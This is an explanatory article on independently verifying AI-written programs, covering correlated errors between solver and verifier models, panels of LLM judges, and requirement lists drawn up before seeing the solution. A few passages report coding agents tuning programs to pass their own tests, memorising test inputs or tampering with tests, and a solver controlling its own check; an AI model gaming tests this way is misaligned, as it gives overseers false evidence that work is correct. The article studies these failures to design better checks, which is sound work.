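# Independent verification of AI-produced solutions

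## Why a solver's own check misses its errors

Independent verification means that whoever checks the work had no hand in producing it. Engineers of aircraft and spacecraft software have asked for this for decades. The question has come up again with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Such an agent often reads a task, writes the program and its tests, fixes whatever fails, and then reports that the work is ready. As Sion and April (2026) observe in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the evidence that the program works is then a set of passing tests that the agent wrote itself and may have adjusted along the way.

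Whatever led the system to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. A simple example shows how.

### The circle task

A program has to decide whether three points in a plane fit inside a circle of radius r (a point on the edge counts as inside). That sentence is the *specification*, the written statement of what the task requires. The AI system that writes the program is the *solver*. The *verifier* judges the result and may be another model, an ordinary program, a proof checker or a person.

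The points fit exactly when the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of at most r. Suppose the solver instead compares r with the radius of a more familiar circle, the one that passes through all three points. For a triangle with sides a, b and c and area K, this radius is abc/(4K). If no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees, the two circles are identical and the program answers correctly. If one angle is obtuse, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter and contains the third point in its interior, so the circle through all three points is larger. The program then returns "no" for some triples that do fit.

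The solver now tests its program on an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, for which both circles have a radius of 1/√3, or about 0.577. The program returns "yes" for r = 0.6 and "no" for r = 0.5. Both answers are right, so the solver reports success.

A test like this has two parts, an input and a rule that settles whether the output is right. The rule, or the program that applies it, is the *oracle*. Here the oracle is the solver's own expectation. Passing the faulty program is a *false accept*, and failing a correct program is a *false reject*. A verifier's false-accept rate is the share of wrong solutions it passes, and its false-reject rate is the share of correct solutions it fails. Judging a verifier requires both rates, since a verifier that accepts everything never commits a false reject. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) formally defines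 the same quantities as false positive and false negative rates, for a verifier that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 1 or 0.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave coding agents the specification of a small missile-defence program from the 1980s, in which several conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of given radius. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a screen of 200 random cases, but 21 of those 48 failed at least once on a million further inputs. The main fault was the one described above, using the circle through the points instead of the smallest circle around them. The screen was unlikely to catch it, because most of the faulty programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 of the million inputs, and a program that fails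 on 400 in a million will pass 200 random tests more than nine times out of ten.

### Three ways the solver's check goes wrong

A solver may take "fit inside a circle of radius r" to mean that the circle through the points has a radius of at most r. Its code and the expected answers in its tests then both follow that reading. Adding more tests would not help, because even if the solver added an obtuse triangle, it would work out the expected answer with the same wrong formula, and the program would match it again. Sion and April describe the result as a program and a test suite that match each other but not the specification. Repairs can make this worse, since a solver that can edit both the tests and the code may let them drift away from the task together.

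A solver can also read the specification correctly and still test only the cases it thought of. The equilateral test checks the program's output against the correct answer, but it doesn't cover obtuse triangles. Even if the program handles those correctly, the tests provide no evidence of it, and a later edit that breaks the obtuse case will still pass them.

This is the only failure that Sion and April observed in an experiment. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services (documents and payments, room booking, equipment loans), each from ten written requirements, along with its own tests. All the final programs were correct. To measure how well the tests would detect errors, they used 46 *seeded faults*, which are errors put into a correct program on purpose. The solver's tests caught 85.1% of them on average. A second instance of the same model worked in a *fresh context* (a new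 conversation that contains nothing the solver wrote except the solution under test) and wrote tests first from the specification alone, then with the program in view. Its tests caught 95.4%.

In the payments service, a client attaches a key to each request so that a retry does not pay twice, and the specification ties that key to the user. The solver's program did this correctly every time, but its tests never checked it. The solver's tests missed two seeded faults of this kind in all ten trials, while the fresh verifier caught them in six. Both faults tied an identifier to the login session instead of the user. On the equipment loans, however, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults. Nobody knows how closely seeded faults resemble the ones agents make unprompted.

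Writing many more tests may not make up for a solver's blind spots. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that neither doubling the number of tests nor combining several independent suites matched the effectiveness of tests derived from a written specification.

The check can also fail even when the solver has misunderstood and overlooked nothing. A solver that stops as soon as its tests pass ends up working towards passing them, and far more programs pass a handful of tests than satisfy the specification. For example, a program that returns "yes" whenever r exceeds 0.577 passes both equilateral tests without using the coordinates. Sion and April measure this with an *evaluation gap*, the share of programs that pass the tests the solver can see minus the share that pass hidden tests of the same specification. The gap was zero on their three services.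 In a pilot with 20 short coding tasks they found one case, which they attribute to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification. They cite other studies, on larger tasks and under stronger pressure, in which agents memorised test inputs or tampered with the tests, so the failure does occur, but not necessarily when a strong solver has a precise specification.

A second check helps more with some of these failures than others. It helps most with incomplete testing, because a verifier that works from the specification will find some cases the solver missed. It helps with a misreading only if the verifier forms its own reading. A verifier that starts from the solver's code, explanation or tests is likely to adopt the same misreading, and one that sees none of these may still make the same mistake. A second set of tests helps when the first has become a target, as long as the solver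 cannot see the second set. Sion and April therefore send the solver only *counterexamples*, permitted inputs on which the program gives a wrong result, and withhold the tests.

Checking a solution against its specification can't catch an error in the specification. If whoever wrote the circle task needed a circle centred on the origin, but the specification didn't require one, a flawless verifier would pass a useless program. Sion and April leave this problem to a human, who approves in advance what the verifier must demonstrate.

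### Models that check as they go

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that language models rarely corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback. Sion and April still cite this result, but models have changed since. Lu and colleagues searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, both trained in extended reasoning, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. The counts do not measure whether the models caught any errors when they paused.

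*Self-verification*, in which the model that produced a solution also judges it, still brought the smallest improvement of any pairing that Lu and colleagues tried. They attribute this to models checking their work as they solve, which leaves few errors for an extra check to find, though models also tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The 2023 finding is therefore out of date as a general claim about models, but its practical consequence mostly still holds. The errors that reach a verifier today are presumably ones the solver has already checked and missed, so the same model is a poor choice for finding them.

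### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and a check that deserves the word in one sense may not deserve it in another.

*Independence of context* means the verifier does not see the solver's conversation, reasoning or tests. For the circle task, the verifier would work in a new conversation containing only the specification and the program.

*Independence of model* means that a different model judges the solution. *Cross-family verification* also requires that model to come from a different family, as when a Qwen model checks a program written by a Llama model.

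*Independence of method and evidence* means that the verifier uses a different method and different data from the solver. For example, to check whether three points fit inside a circle of radius r, a verifier could search a fine grid of possible centres for one within distance r of all three, without using the formula that misled the solver.

*Independence of authority* concerns who starts, configures and stops the check. If the solver is allowed to coarsen the grid or stop the search because it takes too long, the solver still controls the verdict.

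Each kind can be present while the other three are missing:

| Check on the circle program | Context | Model | Method and evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model reviews the program in a fresh context, when the solver asks it to | yes | no | no | no |
| A model from another family joins the solver's conversation and reads its explanation | no | yes | no | no |
| The solver writes and runs the grid search itself | no | no | yes | no |
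| A server outside the solver's control reruns the solver's tests | no | no | no | yes |

Sion and April ran into a case of this by accident. Verifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote tests, and one piece of software ran them all. A bug in that software made every test of a certain form fail, even on correct programs. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. Adding a second company's model did not expose the bug, because both models relied on the same software to run their tests. The bug was discovered when a solver disputed the failures.

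Most of these distinctions have precedents. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, separates technical independence (the checkers form their own understanding of the problem), managerial independence (they answer to different managers) and financial independence (the developers do not control their budget) (IEEE, 2025). NASA's software handbook lists the same three, as did a National Academies report on Space Shuttle software, which also warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut back such checks.

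Sion and April apply the scheme to agents, defining technical independence in terms of context and model. Managerial independence means that the solver's control loop may not start, configure or end the verification. They replace the financial condition with one about incentives, because a verifier whose reward depends on a passing result has the same incentive as the solver. The managerial and incentive conditions both concern authority.

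In aviation, software needs more independent verification when its failure would do more harm. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, sorts software into five levels by the effect of a failure. The European regulator accepts the standard as a means of certification in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Some of the standard's objectives must be met "with independence", which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, software whose failure would be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with independence. Software whose failure would be "major" has to meet 62, 8 of them with independence, and software with no effect on safety has no objectives.

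Requiring someone else to check a solution is a modest demand for agents. It is unclear whether a fresh copy of the solver's model would count as someone else. Another person clearly counts, but may make the same mistake as the solver.

### Separate authors, shared errors

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson measured how often programmers working separately make the same mistake. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on each output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

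Individually, the programs were reliable: six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the failure rates in the study's table would imply about 126 such inputs. Errors that fall on the same cases more often than their separate rates predict are called *correlated errors*. Having the programs written at two different universities did not prevent them, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

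Forty years later, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The two studies disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson ruled that out for their own programs, since an earlier project had already cleaned up the document and none of the common faults seemed to them to involve an ambiguity. Knight and Leveson are more convincing on the circle task. The original condition, that three points "cannot all be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius, is unambiguous, yet the agents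 computed the wrong circle. Ron and colleagues are more convincing on the conditions about angles. Two mathematically equivalent formulas gave different answers when the program compared numbers to only six significant digits, and the specification did not say which formula to use. A clearer specification would remove the angle problem, but the circle problem would remain unless the specification named the mistake.

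*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence between failures in a broader study of ordinary programming problems. It compared programs by twelve models for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from one model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, so test results can make two models look more independent than they are.

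## Estimating how many errors a second check will remove

When a verifier shares the solver's faults, more wrong solutions get past it. How many more depends on how often the solver is wrong, how often the verifier passes a correct solution, and how often it passes a wrong one.

### What acceptance is worth

Let e be the solver's error rate. The verifier passes a share t of the correct solutions (the *true-accept rate*, which is 1 minus the false-reject rate) and a share f of the wrong ones, which is the false-accept rate. Of all solutions, then, a fraction (1 − e)t are correct and accepted, and a fraction ef are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is therefore

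(1 − e)t / ((1 − e)t + ef) = 1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))(f/t)).

Suppose a solver gets 200 of 1,000 tasks wrong (e = 0.2) and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions (t = 0.95). If the verifier also accepts 10% of wrong solutions (f = 0.10), it passes 760 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, so 97.4% of what it accepts is correct. If it accepts 60% of wrong solutions (f = 0.60), it passes the same 760 correct solutions but 120 wrong ones, and that share drops to 86.4%.

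*Verifier gain* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. Here it is 17.4 points for the better verifier and 6.4 for the worse. (Lu and colleagues used this measure to compare 37 models as verifiers.) The gain cannot exceed e, so if a solver errs on 2% of tasks, even a perfect verifier adds only 2 points. If f equals t, the gain is zero, because the verifier rejects correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate.

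The formula is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that a solution is wrong are e/(1 − e), or 1 to 4 in the example. Acceptance multiplies those odds by f/t. So for a given solver, the verifier with the lower f/t always leaves a smaller share of errors among the solutions it accepts, even if it is worse at solving the tasks itself.

Suppose one verifier can solve 90% of the tasks but tends to make the same mistakes as the solver, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.60. Another can solve only 70% and often rejects correct work that it can't follow, but it makes different mistakes from the solver, with t = 0.80 and f = 0.10. The weaker model has an f/t of 0.125, compared with 0.63 for the stronger one, and 97.0% of the solutions it accepts are correct, compared with 86.4%. However, it also rejects 160 correct solutions, compared with 40, and somebody has to redo or re-examine those. If that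 extra work costs more than the weaker model saves by preventing errors, the stronger model may still be the better choice.

Both f and t depend on the solver as well as the verifier. A model that catches nine in ten of one solver's errors may catch four in ten of another's, so f has to be measured on wrong solutions written by the solver in question.

### Why errors coincide without contact

The verifier's own error rate can replace that measurement of f only if the verifier's errors are independent of the solver's. A verifier that answers a yes/no question for itself, and accepts the solver's answer if the two match, passes a wrong answer exactly when it makes the same error. If the errors were independent, f would equal the verifier's error rate, and two systems that each err on 6% of cases would err together on about 0.36%.

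Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this estimate is too optimistic. For each case x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program written from the specification fails on x. Two authors who never meet produce programs that both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent across all cases, the joint failure rate would be the square of the mean failure rate. The actual rate is higher by the variance in failure probability across cases, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. The two authors do not communicate, and their failures on any single case are independent, but they fail together more often than the squared mean would suggest because both tend to fail on the hard cases.

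Suppose two programs each have a failure probability of 0.01 on 90% of cases and 0.5 on the other 10%. Each program then fails on 5.9% of cases overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of cases. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times as much. If one program is the solver and the other the verifier, f, the share of the solver's errors that the verifier misses, is 2.5/5.9, or 43%, rather than the 5.9% expected under independence.

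The same formula shows why asking one model twice can be nearly useless. If a model always fails on 5.9% of cases and never on the rest, θ is 1 or 0, both runs fail on the same 5.9%, and f is 100%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs written by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each case, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the chance that both programs fail is

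E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Two programs can fail together less often than independent ones would if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. On the circle task, the grid search handles the obtuse triangles that the solver's formula gets wrong, but it can fail when the points only just fit and the right centre falls between grid points.

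In this example, the failure probabilities stay the same, but each method has its own hard 10% of cases, with no overlap. The table compares the outcomes for a yes/no task in which the solver is right 94.1% of the time and the verifier accepts matching answers.

| Hard cases | Both fail | False-accept rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 0.35% | 5.9% | 99.6% |
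| The same for both | 2.5% | 43% | 97.3% |
| Different for each | 0.11% | 1.8% | 99.9% |

Real tasks will rarely separate so neatly. Some cases, such as those with an ambiguous specification, are hard for every method. Ron and colleagues note in their account of the theory that programmers with the same training and reference works tend to misread the same passages. Only an experiment can settle whether changing the model counts as changing the method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

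### Forty-eight programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson's student programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 23 models in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Each agent got the specification, 15 worked examples and a reference version of the function that compares numbers, but no hint about algorithms. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program, which the researchers had checked with 82 unit tests.

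Of the 21 configurations that failed the 200-case screen, 12 had not delivered the required program, 5 had produced programs that crashed, and only 4 gave wrong answers. The 48 programs that passed were then run on the million inputs.

If the programs failed independently, 115 coincident failures would be expected, but 429 were observed. Ron and colleagues calculated the expected number from each program's failure rate. They worked out the chance that no program fails on a given input and the chance that exactly one does, then subtracted both from one to get the chance that two or more fail. Most of the 115 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the expected number would be about 30.

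Changing the agent system helped about as little as changing the language. Where both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system.

The published counts are consistent with each other if 18 of the 48 programs share one set of 419 failing inputs and 16 of those 18 fail nowhere else. Ron and colleagues do not put it this way, but the assumption reproduces their voting results exactly. It also gives a false-accept rate. If the solver uses one of these 18 programs and the verifier is drawn at random from the other 47, the verifier has a 17/47 (36%) chance of also failing on each of the 419 inputs. A comparison misses the error if the two wrong outputs match. Based on the admitted programs' average failure rate of 0.04%, one would expect almost no such cases.

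Ron and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about redundancy. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But much of this improvement came from removing errors that one program made alone. The one bad program contributes 218 of the 387, and any two sound programs outvote it. Voting can't remove an error that most of a group shares. The 5,406 groups that contain two or more of the 18 programs with the shared fault each fail on all 419 inputs, and they account for practically all of the remaining 131.

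That result comes from one specification, with one program per configuration. Nogueira and colleagues used 224 problems and measured the loss from correlated failures in a way that can be applied to other tasks. They calculated how much reliability a vote would add if programs failed independently, then measured what share of that gain the vote achieved. The share was 43% for groups of three programs and 44% for groups of five. When all the programs came from one model, it fell to 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Programming language made a smaller difference: groups of three achieved 44% with different languages and 37% with the same one. Prompts made hardly any difference, with 44% for different prompts and 41% for the same prompt.

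The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three programs and 91% for a vote of five. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where a second check would be most useful.

Nogueira and colleagues analyse edge cases separately from ordinary ones, but they calculate the expected overlap as if every test were equally hard. Part of the excess they report is therefore just the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. This does not affect an estimate of f, because a wrong solution goes undetected either way. But it matters to someone hoping to lower f by using a different model, because the replacement will also fail any test that every model fails.

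Ron and colleagues call redundancy useful, while Nogueira and colleagues advise measuring the strongest single model before paying for several. Both recommendations can be right. Voting beats an average program, so it is worth having when nobody knows which program is best. This was the case in the missile-defence experiment, where 27 programs were flawless on the million inputs but the 200-case screen did not distinguish them from the other 21. If one model is known to be better than the rest, adding weaker voters may only make the results worse.

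### How many votes a panel is worth

Some checks use a panel of models as judges and accept a solution when most of them approve. Panels need a way to express how much the members' errors overlap, and survey statisticians have long had one. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the errors of n judges are independent, averaging them divides the variance by n. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variance shrinks only by a factor of

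n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

so the panel carries as much information as that many independent judges. This is the *effective number of votes*. As n grows it approaches 1/r and never passes it. With r = 0.2, a thousand judges are worth fewer than five.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to ten judges picking the better of two responses. The judges were five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways. Their mean error correlation over 1,133 pairs of responses was 0.206, so the formula gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5 votes.

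In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an even smaller number for a more varied panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority among 100 human annotators. The mean error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to infer which judges to trust, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

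Unanimous verdicts were weaker evidence than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with Kohli's figure of about 0.02% for independent judges. People also disagree on some of these items, so a verdict counted as wrong may only be a minority opinion. That objection doesn't apply to Kohli's additional test on pairs of responses with fixed answers, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time but was worth only 2.0 independent votes.

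Kohli also asked whether difficulty alone explains the overlap, as it would in Eckhardt and Lee's model. After sorting the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, Kohli could attribute only 7% of the gap to difficulty, or 14% with a finer sorting. These figures are weaker evidence against Eckhardt and Lee's model than they seem, because θ(x) is the chance that a language model fails on the case, and an item on which people readily agree can be hard for every language model.

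Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In one of their comparisons, a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges had 3.8 effective votes and a panel of three frontier models had only 1.4, yet the frontier models' majority vote was more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

An average correlation can also hide a group of judges who share a bias. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on selected examples so that such judges were wrong together. As the share of these examples rose to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel then appeared to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. Anyone who relies on the formula should therefore check the correlations between individual judges as well as the mean.

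### Whether better models err more alike

If models from different companies grow more alike as they improve, f could rise even as e falls. Two studies from 2025 found signs of this. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), used public results from two leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and examined questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when company and architecture differed.

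This agreement rate is one of two factors in f. A verifier that solves the task and compares answers passes a wrong solution only if it is also wrong and reaches the same answer. If it is wrong on half of the tasks the solver gets wrong, and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, f is 0.30. If their answers matched at the random rate of one in three, f would be 0.17. For the solver with e = 0.2 and t = 0.95, 92.7% of accepted solutions are correct when f is 0.30, and 95.8% when f is 0.17.

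Kim and colleagues saw the same mechanism when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of models more accurate than the grader, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the grader's own answer was wrong.

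Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for accuracy. They took how often two models agree, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divided by the largest possible excess, so that zero means independence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

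They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

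The evidence for both trends comes from multiple-choice questions, and this format may exaggerate them. The options are few, and often one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. A weak model picks wrong options more or less at random, while a strong one rules out the absurd options and picks the most tempting one, so two strong models will match more often even if they reason quite differently. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and so can't separate this effect from real convergence. Errors in the answer key would have a similar result, since two models that both answer correctly would count as sharing a mistake. A program or a proof can go wrong in many more ways than a question has options. Goel and colleagues add that their results are correlations and don't show that similarity causes the judges' bias.

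Evidence from other tasks seems to conflict. Nogueira and colleagues compared twelve models on code and found that the stronger ones had more distinctive failures. Hossain and colleagues found the opposite when models judged responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models given the same kind of prompt.

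The findings conflict less when we consider which models each study compared. In the coding study, the least correlated pair was GPT-OSS, which solved 80% of its problems, and Gemini-2.0-flash, which solved 45%. Hossain and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small ones. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, compared models of similar accuracy. Together, the results suggest that strong models' errors resemble those of other strong models more than those of weak ones. Which company made a model matters less, as frontier judges from different providers had a mean correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

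So a frontier model from another company may be a less independent verifier than it appears, and a weaker model may help. Whether it helps enough depends on t as well as f, because a model that often fails to follow correct solutions will often reject them. None of these studies measured f and t for current frontier models checking each other's programs.

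## Writing the requirements without looking at the solution

A verifier may repeat the solver's mistake even if it is a different model. The order of the work is easier to control, and the verifier can determine what the task requires before it sees the solution.

The result is a *requirement list*, which breaks the specification into single conditions that the verifier can check separately. Sion and April call their version a Verification Contract and want a person to approve it before any program exists. The list's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person can still read it when the program is too long to review.

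### Drawing up the list

The verifier starts in a fresh context with the specification and the solution's public interface (the functions or requests it offers, with their inputs and outputs). The interface lets it write checks that will run. The verifier does not see the program's code or the solver's tests or explanations.

It then splits each sentence of the specification into single conditions. Sion and April illustrate this with a requirement for a document service: "A user can read only the documents they own." Users can open a document by its identifier, see it in a list, find it by searching or download it in an export. A program may restrict access through one of these routes but not another, so each route needs its own condition.

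The list has to keep exact values and words such as "only", "every" and "at most" from the specification. Suppose the specification also requires sessions to expire after 30 minutes without activity. If the list just has "sessions expire", a program that logs users out after a day will pass. If it has "sessions expire after 30 minutes", a correct program that keeps an active user logged in for an hour will fail.

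The list should also include outcomes that must never happen and cases where two conditions interact. For software that keeps records between requests, Sion and April recommend testing whole sequences of operations, including forbidden ones such as paying twice. On the document service, for example, deletion and search interact when a user deletes a file and then searches for a phrase from it.

Here is a list for the document service, with Anna and Ben as two of its users:

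| Condition | How to check it | Basis in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can read their own documents | Anna opens her own file | "can read" |
| No direct request returns another user's document | Anna requests Ben's file by its identifier | "only" |
| No list shows another user's document | Anna pages through the whole list | "only" |
| No search finds another user's document | Anna searches for a phrase that only Ben's file contains | "only" |
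| No export contains another user's document | Anna exports everything she can | "only" |
| An expired session gives no access | Anna requests her own file after 30 minutes without activity | the rule on sessions |
| A deleted document never comes back | Anna deletes a file, then tries all four routes | needs a rule on deletion |

The condition that owners can read their own documents is easy to forget. Without it, a program that refuses every request would pass. The condition about deleted documents needs support from elsewhere in the specification, because the sentence about ownership does not cover deletion. Sion and April include it in their sample contract, where a person has to approve it. A verifier working alone should add it only if the specification has a rule on deletion, and otherwise record it as a question.

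A solver's own list of requirements would probably cover direct requests, because whoever writes the ownership check tends to put it in the function that opens a document and then test that function. Search and export may fetch documents through other code, so the solver can easily leave them out. Requirements for identifiers that outlast a login session are even easier to miss. One such identifier is a cursor, which a client sends back to request the next page of a long list. In Sion and April's study, the solver correctly tied both cursors and payment keys to the user but tested neither.

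Writing each condition out in full makes such gaps easier to see. In *INTERLOCK*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) describe a way to generate office tasks for training agents, where each task has a private list of criteria. For every obligation, they record the evidence that establishes it, the objects it covers, when it applies, and what must then be true. For the search condition, the evidence is the sentence about ownership, and the objects are all documents that belong to someone else. The condition applies whenever a logged-in user searches, and the results must then contain nothing from those documents. Someone who has to write out "all documents that belong to someone else" is more likely to wonder whether that includes archived files or old versions.

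The verifier next separates essential conditions from minor ones. Every condition in the table is essential, whereas a rule about the order of search results would be minor. Without this distinction, a solution could make up for leaking a document by getting a dozen minor details right. When Hao and colleagues calculate partial scores, a solution that fails an essential criterion gets no credit for any criterion in that group. The distinction also helps the verifier decide how much evidence each requirement needs. Sion and April would accept a few examples for a text formatter but not for access control.

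Some questions have no answer in the specification, such as whether an administrator may read all documents. If the verifier picks an answer, it will reject every program that implements the other one. It should write the question down and leave the answer to whoever owns the specification.

The verifier then freezes the list, ideally by storing a copy that neither it nor the solver can change. It sees the solution only after this step, and may then add checks based on the code. For example, if the program sends large exports through a separate routine, the verifier can add an export big enough to trigger that routine. It can also make small deliberate changes to the program to see whether its tests detect them.

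The verifier may not alter the frozen conditions. If it sees a program fail a condition, it could come to accept the interpretation of the task that the program implements and relax the condition, which would undo the benefit of the first pass. If a frozen condition turns out to be wrong, it stays on record until someone decides whether the test or the solution is at fault.

### How much splitting helps

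The measured benefit of splitting a task into conditions is modest. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which agents carry out through a command line, and measured how often it scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task. They replaced one broad question about correctness with three narrower ones: whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure.

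The model ranked the pair correctly 75.2% to 76.4% of the time with any one of these questions, and 78.3% of the time with the average of all three. Some of this gain may come from averaging three scores, since repeating an evaluation 16 times with the same criteria raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. The result supports asking several narrow questions, but Kwok and colleagues used the same three for every task, so it doesn't measure what a list derived from the particular task would add. It also concerns choosing between two attempts, which is easier than deciding whether a single attempt is correct.

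### An experiment on the order of work

Sion and April also used their seeded faults to compare the two passes. They wrote the documents and payments service themselves. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the room-booking service and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the equipment-loan service, including the seeded faults. They discarded a fourth service, written by Gemini 3, because it was still unusable after repeated corrections. They ran each of the three remaining services five times, for 15 runs in total.

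For each run, the solver wrote its own tests, and fresh verifiers wrote tests under four arrangements: from the specification alone, with the code in view from the start, in both passes with the solver's model (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and in both passes with GPT-5.5. The verifiers worked directly from the specification, without writing a requirement list for a person to approve, so the experiment tests the order of work and not the list.

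A *false oracle* is a test that checks for something the specification does not require, and so can fail a correct program. For each set of tests, the table gives the share of seeded faults it caught, the share of its tests that were false oracles, and how many of the 15 correct programs it would have blocked.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught | False oracles | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
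| The solver | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, code in view | 93.7% | 1.0% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, both passes | 95.4% | 0.7% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both passes | 85.1% | 2.3% | 0 of 15 |

The blocked programs in the table are those still blocked after the researchers fixed the bug in the software that ran the tests. Before the fix, the two-pass tests blocked 14 of the 15. The detection figures are from before the fix and slightly understate the verifiers' performance, because the bug had disabled some of their tests.

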